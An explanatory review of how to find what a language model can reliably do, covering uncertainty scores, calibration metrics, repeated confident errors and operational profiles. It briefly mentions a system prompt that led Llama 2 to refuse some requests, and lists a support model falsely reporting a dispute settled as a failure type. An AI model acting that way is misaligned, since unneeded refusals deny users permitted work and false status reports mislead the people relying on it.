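# Finding what a language model can reliably do: indicators beyond uncertainty

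## What a capability boundary is and how an indicator of it is judged

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM can handle one kind of request correctly almost every time and often fail on another that looks much the same to the user, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. The capability boundary is the line between the requests a model handles reliably and those it often gets wrong. Much of the research on locating this boundary relies on uncertainty scores, which are numbers meant to measure how unsure a model is of an answer.

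In *Look Before You Leap*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested twelve such uncertainty scores on text and programming tasks. They found the scores helpful but incomplete, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. They suggested that "other possibly useful quality indicators besides uncertainty" might describe the boundary better, and named behavioural testing as a candidate. This kind of testing checks whether an output has properties that any acceptable output must have. They set aside comparing a request with the model's training data, because outsiders usually cannot see that data. The paper left open which indicators, meaning measurable signals of any sort, predict whether a model will succeed on a request or has succeeded on it. Answering this requires a definition of the boundary that an experiment can check, and a way to score a signal against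 it.

### One model, many boundaries

A capability boundary exists only for a stated job and a stated success rate. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, put this into a formula. Take a model *m*, a task *t* and a measure of difficulty *d*, such as the number of reasoning steps. The boundary at accuracy *K* is the greatest difficulty at which the model still reaches *K*:

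B(*t* | *m*) = sup { *d* : Acc(*t* | *d*, *m*) = *K* }

The framework's tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the exact figures are out of date. In multiplication, accuracy stayed above 90% for products up to about 220,000 and fell below 10% for products above 2 million. In planning the solution to a mathematical problem, accuracy was above 90% for fewer than two reasoning steps and below 10% for more than four. The results still show a wide range of partial success between the 90% and 10% thresholds, so a company that requires 90% accuracy faces a different boundary from one that can accept 50%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy considerably in that range but did not help with requests beyond the 10% threshold. *RBF++* (2025), which extends the framework, keeps both thresholds.

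The boundary also depends on the set-up in which the model is used. On a set of long arithmetic word problems, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy from 57% to 72% by giving the model a calculation tool, and to 78% by having it write its reasoning as a program. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an "operational" capability boundary as the observed split between questions a model solves and questions it does not, under one fixed evaluation set-up. If the prompt, tools or token limit change, the boundary may need to be measured again.

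The subject of a task is a poor guide to which side of a model's capability boundary it falls on. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that performance varied widely between prediction tasks built on the same dataset, and that broad subject expertise did not explain the variation. Describing a model as "good at medicine" would therefore leave out most of what a hospital needs to know. Chen and colleagues could draw clear boundaries because multiplication has a natural scale of difficulty. Most business requests have no such scale, so an indicator in effect substitutes for the missing *d*.

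### Why knowledge is only part of capability

A related literature studies the "knowledge boundary" of LLMs, a phrase with at least three meanings. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey, treat a piece of knowledge as a set of questions with their answers, all expressing the same fact. They then distinguish three boundaries, each lying inside the next:

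- The outward boundary encloses what a model demonstrably knows: it answers correctly under every wording that the testers tried.
- The parametric boundary encloses everything stored in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At least one wording, perhaps one that nobody has tried, draws out the right answer.
- The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can express as questions and answers.

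The distinctions matter because each case needs a different remedy. When a fact lies between the outward and parametric boundaries, a better prompt may be enough. When people know a fact and the model does not, as with events after its training, the system has to look the fact up. When nobody knows the answer, the model should decline or ask what the user means. A company observes only the outward boundary, so one wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. The survey states that it does not formally define knowledge, and that some kinds, such as mathematical knowledge, do not divide neatly into single facts.

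A complete account of what a model knows would still leave out much of what it can do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish knowledge boundaries, which concern factual coverage, from capability boundaries, which concern the tasks a model can reliably solve. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to multiply large numbers because it could not carry out a long procedure without a mistake, not because it lacked a fact that a search engine could have supplied.

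### Three families of uncertainty score

Scores based on token probabilities take the least computation. At each step an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a score can summarise the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. But the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris". A model that splits its probability between them appears uncertain, although it has only one answer. Token probabilities therefore mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains.

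Scores based on the spread of samples avoid part of this problem. The user gives the model the same request several times and measures how far the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten match, the self-consistency score is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the answers by meaning, putting two together only if each implies the other, and then measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. All such scores assume that agreement among answers is a sign of correctness, which *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the consistency hypothesis. The assumption fails when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* warns that consistent output is not the same as reliable knowledge.

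The third family is stated confidence, where the user asks the model for a probability that it is right. This works through any interface, and the user can ask before the model attempts the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models in advance how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model tested overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

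All of these scores come from the model's own output. They don't directly measure properties of the request, such as its length or the abilities it demands, which is one reason to expect other indicators to add information.

### Doubt about one answer and the expected success rate

LLMs usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between predicting whether a particular answer is correct and predicting the model's expected accuracy on the request, which is the share of correct answers it would give over unlimited samples. The paper uses "capability calibration" to mean agreement between a confidence score and this expected accuracy.

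Suppose a model solves a request 70% of the time, and every attempt is given a score of 0.7. The score equals the model's expected accuracy, so its capability error, the squared difference between the two, is zero. Measured against the individual answers, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is also the variance of the outcomes, 0.7 × 0.3. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the capability error equals the average error on single responses minus the variance in correctness. A score can therefore have a large error on single answers only because the model sometimes solves a request and sometimes fails it.

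The difference mattered when Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition mathematics problem would succeed. For the model Qwen3-8B, they compared perfect information about one sampled answer with a probe that estimated expected accuracy. The probe was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one attempt, the mean squared errors were similar, at 0.054 for the perfect information and 0.047 for the probe. With 64 attempts, they were 0.154 and 0.013.

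Measuring expected accuracy takes many runs. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request, which leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points. Even a long run of failures doesn't show that a model can never succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that a model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

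Expected accuracy defines a capability boundary, since the boundary is a matter of success rates. A company also needs expected accuracy to decide, before any model runs, where to send a request. But a request well inside a 90% boundary can still produce a wrong answer one time in ten, and only a signal about the individual answer can detect that error, so a complete system may benefit from both.

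### Scoring a signal: AUROC, calibration and coverage

The table below gives two scores for each of ten invented answers, six of which are correct. Score A varies from answer to answer, while Score B is always 0.60.

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | correct | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 5 | correct | 0.92 | 0.60 |
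| 6 | correct | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 8 | correct | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.77 | 0.60 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random success above a random failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score A ranks the correct answer higher in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.83. Score B ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

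Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed success rates. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping answers into bins by score and averaging the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The top five answers under Score A have an average score of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.16. The bottom five have an average score of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.44, so the ECE is 0.30. With ten bins of one answer each, it would be 0.38. This illustrates why Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method ranks best. Score B has an ECE of zero because it predicts 60% and 60% of the answers are correct.

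Coverage is the share of requests for which a system accepts the model's answer instead of passing the request to a person or another process. If the company accepts answers with a Score A of at least 0.96, coverage is 30% and every accepted answer is right. At a threshold of 0.90, coverage rises to 60% and one in six accepted answers is wrong. With Score B, the company can only accept every answer, of which four in ten are wrong, or accept none.

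Score B is thus perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this constant score among the ways to "cheat" calibration. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, reflects both calibration and sorting. Score B still gets the better Brier score here, 0.24 against 0.295 for Score A (lower is better), because Score A is so overconfident.

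Real systems produce signals like Score A. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, a 2026 audit of confidence scores in groups of cooperating models, covers 23,391 candidate answers. Stated confidence averaged 79% and accuracy was 52%, for an ECE of 0.278, but the AUROC was a respectable 0.721. Isotonic regression, a correction that learns from labelled cases how to convert each stated confidence into an observed success rate, largely repaired the scale. Afterwards, 14% of the answers had a corrected score of at least 0.7, and 91% of those were right. The correction can merge neighbouring scores but cannot reverse their order, and no correction of this kind could make Score B sort right answers from wrong ones. The ability to sort is therefore the first thing to look for in an indicator.

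Poor calibration still leads to poor decisions until it is corrected. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine simulated contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with even odds that the model could do the work. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and made roughly zero profit.

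### What an indicator needs

A signal with a high AUROC is useless to a company that cannot compute it. Computing it can require a certain level of access to the model, among other things. DNV sorts uncertainty methods by access: black-box methods need only inputs and outputs, grey-box methods also use token probabilities or similar data, and white-box methods need the full model.

| Requirement | What it makes possible | Main obstacle |
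|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probes that read internal activations | Developers of closed models rarely grant access |
| Training data | Direct checks of how familiar a request is | The data is often private or too large to search |
| Labelled cases | Training a predictor, correcting a scale, setting a threshold | Someone has to mark the answers |
| Extra runs | Self-consistency and comparisons across rewordings | Cost and delay grow with each run |
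| The finished answer | Average token probability and checks of required properties | The signal comes too late to avoid the cost of the attempt |

Some indicators have several of these requirements at once. A probe needs weights and labelled cases, but Yang and colleagues estimate that running it takes less computation than generating a single token. Self-consistency takes several times as much computation as answering once, though it can be used without weights or labels. Even when a signal is computed without labels, a company needs labelled cases before it can trust the signal, because AUROC, ECE and the error rate at a given coverage all compare scores with known outcomes. Those cases also have to resemble the operational profile, the mix of requests that the system receives in use.

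## Which errors uncertainty scores miss

Huang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4o, all since overtaken by newer ones, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies, however, have found the same kinds of missed error. Four of the twelve uncertainty scores came from the token probabilities of a single answer, and two from the spread of five sampled answers. The other six were perturbation scores, for which the researchers replaced one token in an answer, let the model continue from there, and measured how much the text changed.

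The study covered 32 combinations of model and dataset for question answering, summarisation and translation. A sampling score had the strongest correlation with answer quality in 21 of them, and a single-answer score in only one. But 18 of those 21 correlations were below 0.6 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

### Subtle errors and false alarms

The programming tests show more clearly which errors the scores miss, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Seven models wrote short Python programs for two standard sets of test problems, HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-3.5 was the hardest model to judge. The best of the twelve scores reached an AUROC of 0.667 on HumanEval and 0.628 on MBPP, and a company choosing a score in advance could expect a lower AUROC. For GPT-4o mini, the best score reached 0.909 on HumanEval. The study appears to have used only 40 HumanEval problems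 for these commercial models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's low figures to the kind of mistakes it made. On MBPP, 40% of its faulty programs passed at least one test, against 27% for GPT-4o. A program that is wrong only for unusual inputs can look much like a correct one. To check this explanation, they tested open models, which sometimes wrote programs that would not run. The best AUROC was on average 0.095 higher when the faulty programs would not run than when they ran but failed some tests. The scores therefore worked best on errors that can be found just by running the program.

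Uncertainty scores also raise false alarms. GPT-3.5 was sampled five times to summarise a news story about a fire in a park. All five summaries reported the fire and said that no one was injured, which were the two facts in the reference summary. But each added different details, such as the park's owner, and this variation produced a high uncertainty score. An ambiguous question can have the same effect.

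When Gemma 2 was asked to summarise an article in which a triathlete describes her training, it instead wrote more sentences in her voice. It did much the same in every sample, so its uncertainty score was low despite the error.

The scores also depended on the prompt. Llama 2 came with a standard system prompt, instructions placed before every request, that led it to open with thanks and sometimes to refuse. When the researchers removed this prompt, the strongest correlation on each dataset grew by an average of 0.272. For translation, its absolute value rose from 0.190 to 0.746. A company that changes its prompt would need to retest its uncertainty score.

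### The same wrong answer every time

Gemma 2's failed summary resembles what Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a self-consistent error. They record the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then sample fifteen more answers with some randomness. If the first answer is wrong and all fifteen samples mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. They call any other error inconsistent.

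The researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. When an error is self-consistent, the sampled answers all mean the same thing, while the samples for some correct answers vary a little in meaning, so those correct answers look more doubtful. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, so it is more informative that scores that do not use sampling also did worse. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for a token-probability score, and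 from 0.76 to 0.63 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true.

The case for agreement is nevertheless strong. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* tested it with 30 answers per request on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and the translation of questions into database queries. On all eight, correct answers were on average more similar to the other answers than wrong ones were. The paper reports AUROC for three of the datasets:

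| Dataset | Agreement among answers | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Database queries | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The pattern is a tendency across many requests. On another set of questions, the researchers had to pool about five questions per group before the difference was statistically significant in 60% of the groups. The pattern was also weaker on two of the database datasets for a model with extra training on database queries. The researchers suggest that such a model's wrong answers may vary less, but they compared it with a different model, so the extra training may not explain the difference.

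These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues. If one set of correct answers serves for both kinds of error, the AUROC over all errors is a weighted average. With *s* as the share of errors that are self-consistent:

AUROC(all) = *s* × AUROC(self-consistent) + (1 − *s*) × AUROC(inconsistent)

If agreement has an AUROC of 0.46 on the errors it cannot detect and 0.88 on the rest, its overall AUROC is about 0.80 when the undetectable errors make up one fifth of the total, which is a good score. If their share rises to one half, the overall AUROC falls to 0.67. Agreement can thus become a worse signal as a model improves, because the model stops making the errors that agreement could detect.

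### Agreement on hard questions

Agreement between a model's samples is least reliable on questions the model often gets wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to problems from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. An exploratory check on three newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence.

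The 48% figure is approximate because students on a graduate course ran the tests separately and did not log the exact model versions (Althoubi, 2026, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*). Some of the agreement also came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

Repeated errors also undermine majority voting, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote over many samples will almost always return the wrong answer, so voting does worse than a single attempt. In Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of GPQA questions for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small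 Llama model. Average accuracy alone would not reveal this harm, because large gains on a few questions still raised it slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

Multiple-choice questions set a further limit, because a model can be right by luck. A lucky guess and an unlucky one look the same to any score computed from the model's output. Althoubi derives the highest AUROC that such a score can reach, on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance of guessing right. The share of questions it knows, *K*, and the ceiling on AUROC are then:

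*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

ceiling = *K*/*a* + ½ × (1 − *K*) × *c*/*a*

The first term in the ceiling is the share of correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect score would rank above every error. The second is the share that it guessed, which no score can rank better than chance. Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. By this formula, it knew 18% of the answers, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The ceiling is therefore 0.735, so agreement's AUROC of 0.605 is less poor than it looks. Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended business requests, so a score's AUROC on multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to its performance on those requests.

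### How reasoning concentrates errors

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested whether this makes their errors more alike, using two Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. A user can switch reasoning on or off in these models without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi ran both Qwen3 models on five benchmarks and sampled eight answers to each problem.

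The measure is a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from those given to a problem are the same. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, the index is:

C = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If four of five wrong answers agree and the fifth differs, the index is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It is 1 if all five agree and 0 if all differ. Only problems with at least two wrong answers count towards the average.

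The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten model-benchmark comparisons. The arrows in the table run from reasoning off to reasoning on. A problem is "at risk" if fewer than half of its samples were correct.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Problems at risk, 8B | Problems at risk, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
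| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, 10 options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

One objection is that a reasoning model makes errors on fewer and harder problems, where any model might make the same mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems to use, and the index rose in the other nine. The individual increases are uncertain, and four of the original ten have confidence intervals that include zero. The evidence is the consistent direction of the change, and it comes from only two models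 in one family.

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, on average cutting the share of problems at risk from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out in majority voting. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement in accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A company that switches reasoning on can therefore expect fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to repeat.

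Agreement was still a useful signal with reasoning on, but slightly weaker. For the larger Qwen3 model, the AUROC of agreement across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 was 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without. The smaller model showed a similar gap. The gap did not appear on every benchmark, and it disappeared when Althoubi compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from different families.

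Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly improved on a plain majority vote, including those that used a trained mix of six signals. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases. An uncertainty score can therefore have a high AUROC and still change almost no decisions.

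### Confident mistakes in code

Uncertainty scores can be weak even when correctness is easy to establish, as in code generation. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. They computed seventeen scores from the generated programs, including token probabilities, disagreement among up to ten samples and a judging model's assessment. For each model and benchmark, the best score had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696.

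No score was best in every case. One measure based on token probabilities did best for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, with an AUROC of 0.681, but was no better than guessing for two of the other models, at 0.503 and 0.506. Six other scores used only the model's processing of the request, before it wrote any code. The best of these reached 0.70 in one setting, but most results fell between 0.52 and 0.62.

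Uncertainty scores miss some faulty programs partly because a token probability measures how expected each piece of code is, while a test checks what the whole program does. In one task, the program had to compare every pair of elements in a list. A faulty solution compared only neighbouring elements, but the model gave its tokens about the same average probability as those of a correct solution. Across the stricter HumanEval, the average token probabilities of correct and faulty programs differed by only about one percentage point.

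On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that call on many software libraries, the relationship reversed for two models. CodeLlama gave its failing programs an average token probability of 0.956 and its passing ones 0.943. Rathnasuriya and Yang then simulated a system that accepts only the programs with the highest average probability:

| Model and benchmark | Pass rate of all programs | Pass rate of accepted programs | Coverage |
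|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP | 65.9% | 80.0% | 25% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP | 71.2% | 67.4% | 25% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% | 10% |

The same score that raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate on one benchmark selected only failures on the other. Rathnasuriya and Yang also recalibrated the scores against known outcomes. This greatly improved the Brier scores, but in most settings they were almost the same as those from always predicting the overall pass rate. In those settings, the recalibrated scores were therefore close to the useless Score B in the earlier example.

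Further training can make a model more confident without making its confidence more informative. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, but the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. For DeepSeek-Coder, the same kind of training raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.57, which is still weak.

All four models are small by current standards, and the tests cover single Python programs. The results don't show how well uncertainty scores work for the much stronger models that companies now use, or for agents that can run and repair their own code.

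### Models that predict their own success

A model's stated confidence might avoid some of these problems, since it can be based on the whole task instead of one token at a time. But Barkan and colleagues found that stated confidence was not reliably more accurate in more capable models. When they tested models' confidence before each attempt at a programming task, newer and larger Llama and GPT models were no better than older ones at predicting which tasks they would solve. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards better predictions.

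The experiment with simulated contracts was in one respect an easy test, because the researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, leaving out borderline cases. A perfect predictor would have earned an average of $0.50 per contract. At the end of the sequence, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, even though they could see a record of their own failures. Like Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models raised their profits mainly by taking on fewer contracts.

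Confidence stated before an attempt can't reflect what a model learns while working on the task. Barkan and colleagues therefore also gave ten models about 500 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, allowing up to 70 uses of a tool, such as a command line, on each task. After every use, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve.

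Early in the work, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and the AUROC improved. Later, their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and the AUROC dropped below its starting value. Several Sonnet models predicted their success much better when asked to reflect on the finished work. This suggests that an estimate late in a long task can be less useful than an early one, and that a separate review at the end may help. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at these predictions than models that did not.

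Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, looked for a change in stated confidence when a model makes an error. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence along the way. Average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9% at the first reasoning error. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of these errors for Llama and fewer than 2% for the other three models.

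The same models did respond to doubt from outside. They corrected themselves more often when Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at the point of the error than when the inserted figure was 95%. The gain ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points. The models could often act on a warning but rarely produced one themselves, so an indicator that located the error could supply it.

### What another indicator would have to catch

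The most important errors that uncertainty scores miss are wrong answers that a model gives every time. Sampling the same model again will not reveal these errors, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the request itself or a second model. Tan and colleagues found that these self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among answers with low uncertainty, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones. But a second model will still miss some of these errors. Ding found that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

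Finding the error in a nearly correct answer requires evidence other than uncertainty scores. A program that fails on one unusual input, or a report with one wrong figure, may be fluent and consistent almost throughout. An indicator would have to examine what the answer does or contains, as behavioural testing does. In a long task, it would also have to detect when the model is not making progress even though its confidence is rising.

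False alarms matter too, because each one sends a correct answer to a person for unnecessary review. To avoid them, an indicator would have to ignore differences that don't affect whether an answer is acceptable, such as the extra details in the summaries of the park fire.

Uncertainty scores are still good at finding questions where a model is unsure of its answer. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.55 when it was right and 0.25 when it was wrong. These are averages, so some confident errors remain.

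Comparing several sampled answers usually reveals more errors than examining one. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small on-device Apple model. Agreement among five answers beat the best single-answer signal by 0.19 AUROC on trivia and 0.11 on mathematical word problems. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared how well the two kinds of score identified failures, using a measure that combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Agreement scored about 0.78 and single-answer uncertainty about 0.42. Disagreement among samples is therefore a sound reason to send a request to a person, but agreement is a much weaker reason to accept an answer without further evidence.

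## Defining the job, its failures and its mix of requests

A company needs labelled cases to test an indicator on the errors that uncertainty scores miss, and it must define the job before it can label them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the company should ask how often a specified group of users will encounter a specified kind of failure, rather than how good a model is in general.

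### What counts as one request and one failure

Zhao illustrates this with a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The unit of work is a whole conversation about one dispute. It can end with an answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up or the conversation reaching its turn limit. The company has to decide in advance how to score each ending, because a handover may be a success for one company and a failure for another. The choice of unit also changes the failure rate. If 2% of replies are wrong and errors are independent, almost 10% of five-reply conversations contain a wrong reply.

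Failures also differ in severity. In Zhao's example, the serious ones include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details and falsely reporting that the dispute is settled. The company accepts the system only if serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations, after allowing for the limited number of tests. The threshold is hypothetical, but with a requirement in this form, testers know exactly what to count.

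A person or a program then has to judge each outcome, and the judge can be wrong. Suppose that 2% of conversations fail, and that a judge catches all of them but also marks 3% of the good conversations as failures. The measured failure rate is 4.9%, more than twice the true rate. Zhao suggests having experts mark a sample of conversations, which the company can use to estimate the errors of a cheaper judge, such as a set of rules or another LLM.

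Agreement between two judges does not rule out a shared bias. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that an answer from another LLM is not independent evidence, because both models may be prone to the same errors. Running a program or taking a physical measurement avoids this problem. Yin's rule is strict, but it fits Ding's finding that models from different providers share confident errors. Human judges also make mistakes. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

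Consider an invented help desk, where an LLM answers questions from technicians who maintain factory machines. The company might define the job like this:

| Item | Definition for the help desk |
|---|---|
| Unit of work | One question, from the technician's first message to an answer or a handover |
| Failure | An answer with a wrong part, cause, instruction or figure; a handover is not a failure |
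| Judge | A senior engineer with the manual and the repair record |
| Severity | Minor if the error wastes time, serious if it could damage a machine or injure someone |
| Conditions of use | Questions in English about one range of machines, with current manuals and a fixed model, prompt and set of tools |

### The operational profile

The definition so far leaves out how often each kind of question occurs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, gave an early account of the operational profile, which lists the inputs a program receives in use and the relative frequency of each. They recommended choosing test cases in the same proportions.

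The profile also makes it possible to combine the failure rates for different requests into one overall rate. In simplified notation, the formula that Zhao gives is:

P(failure) = Σₓ P(*x*) × F(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of requests of type *x*. Zhao states the formula for a program that always responds to an input the same way, so F(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it succeeds. For an LLM, F(*x*) is the probability of failure, or one minus the model's expected accuracy. When *x* is a category of requests, F(*x*) is the average failure rate in that category.

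Suppose that 60% of the help desk's questions are look-ups in a manual, 30% are fault diagnoses and 10% are multi-step calculations. The model fails on 1% of the look-ups, 5% of the diagnoses and 20% of the calculations. The table also shows what happens if the mix shifts to 30% look-ups, 30% diagnoses and 40% calculations.

| Kind of question | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 questions, original mix | Failures per 1,000 questions, shifted mix |
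|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 1% | 6 | 3 |
| Diagnosis | 5% | 15 | 15 |
| Calculation | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| All | | 41 | 98 |

The overall failure rate rises from 4.1% to 9.8%, although the model is the same. Even in the original mix, calculations are a tenth of the questions but cause almost half of the failures. A company that knew only the 4.1% figure would not know where to look for an improvement.

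A mistaken profile can therefore make careful tests misleading. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report an accuracy of 94%. With 100 cats and 900 dogs, the accuracy is 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy for a random German cat or dog is 90.7%.

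Real requests vary in too many ways for anyone to list every combination by hand. A technician's question, for example, has a topic, a machine, a level of detail and perhaps an attached photograph. In Wiesbrock's method, an engineer states how common each feature is and how the features depend on one another, and an algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. For the help desk, the engineer might state that 20% of questions concern older machines and that these questions are more likely than others to ask for a diagnosis. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method for automated trains, where the relevant features, such as weather and signals, are easier to name than those of a written request.

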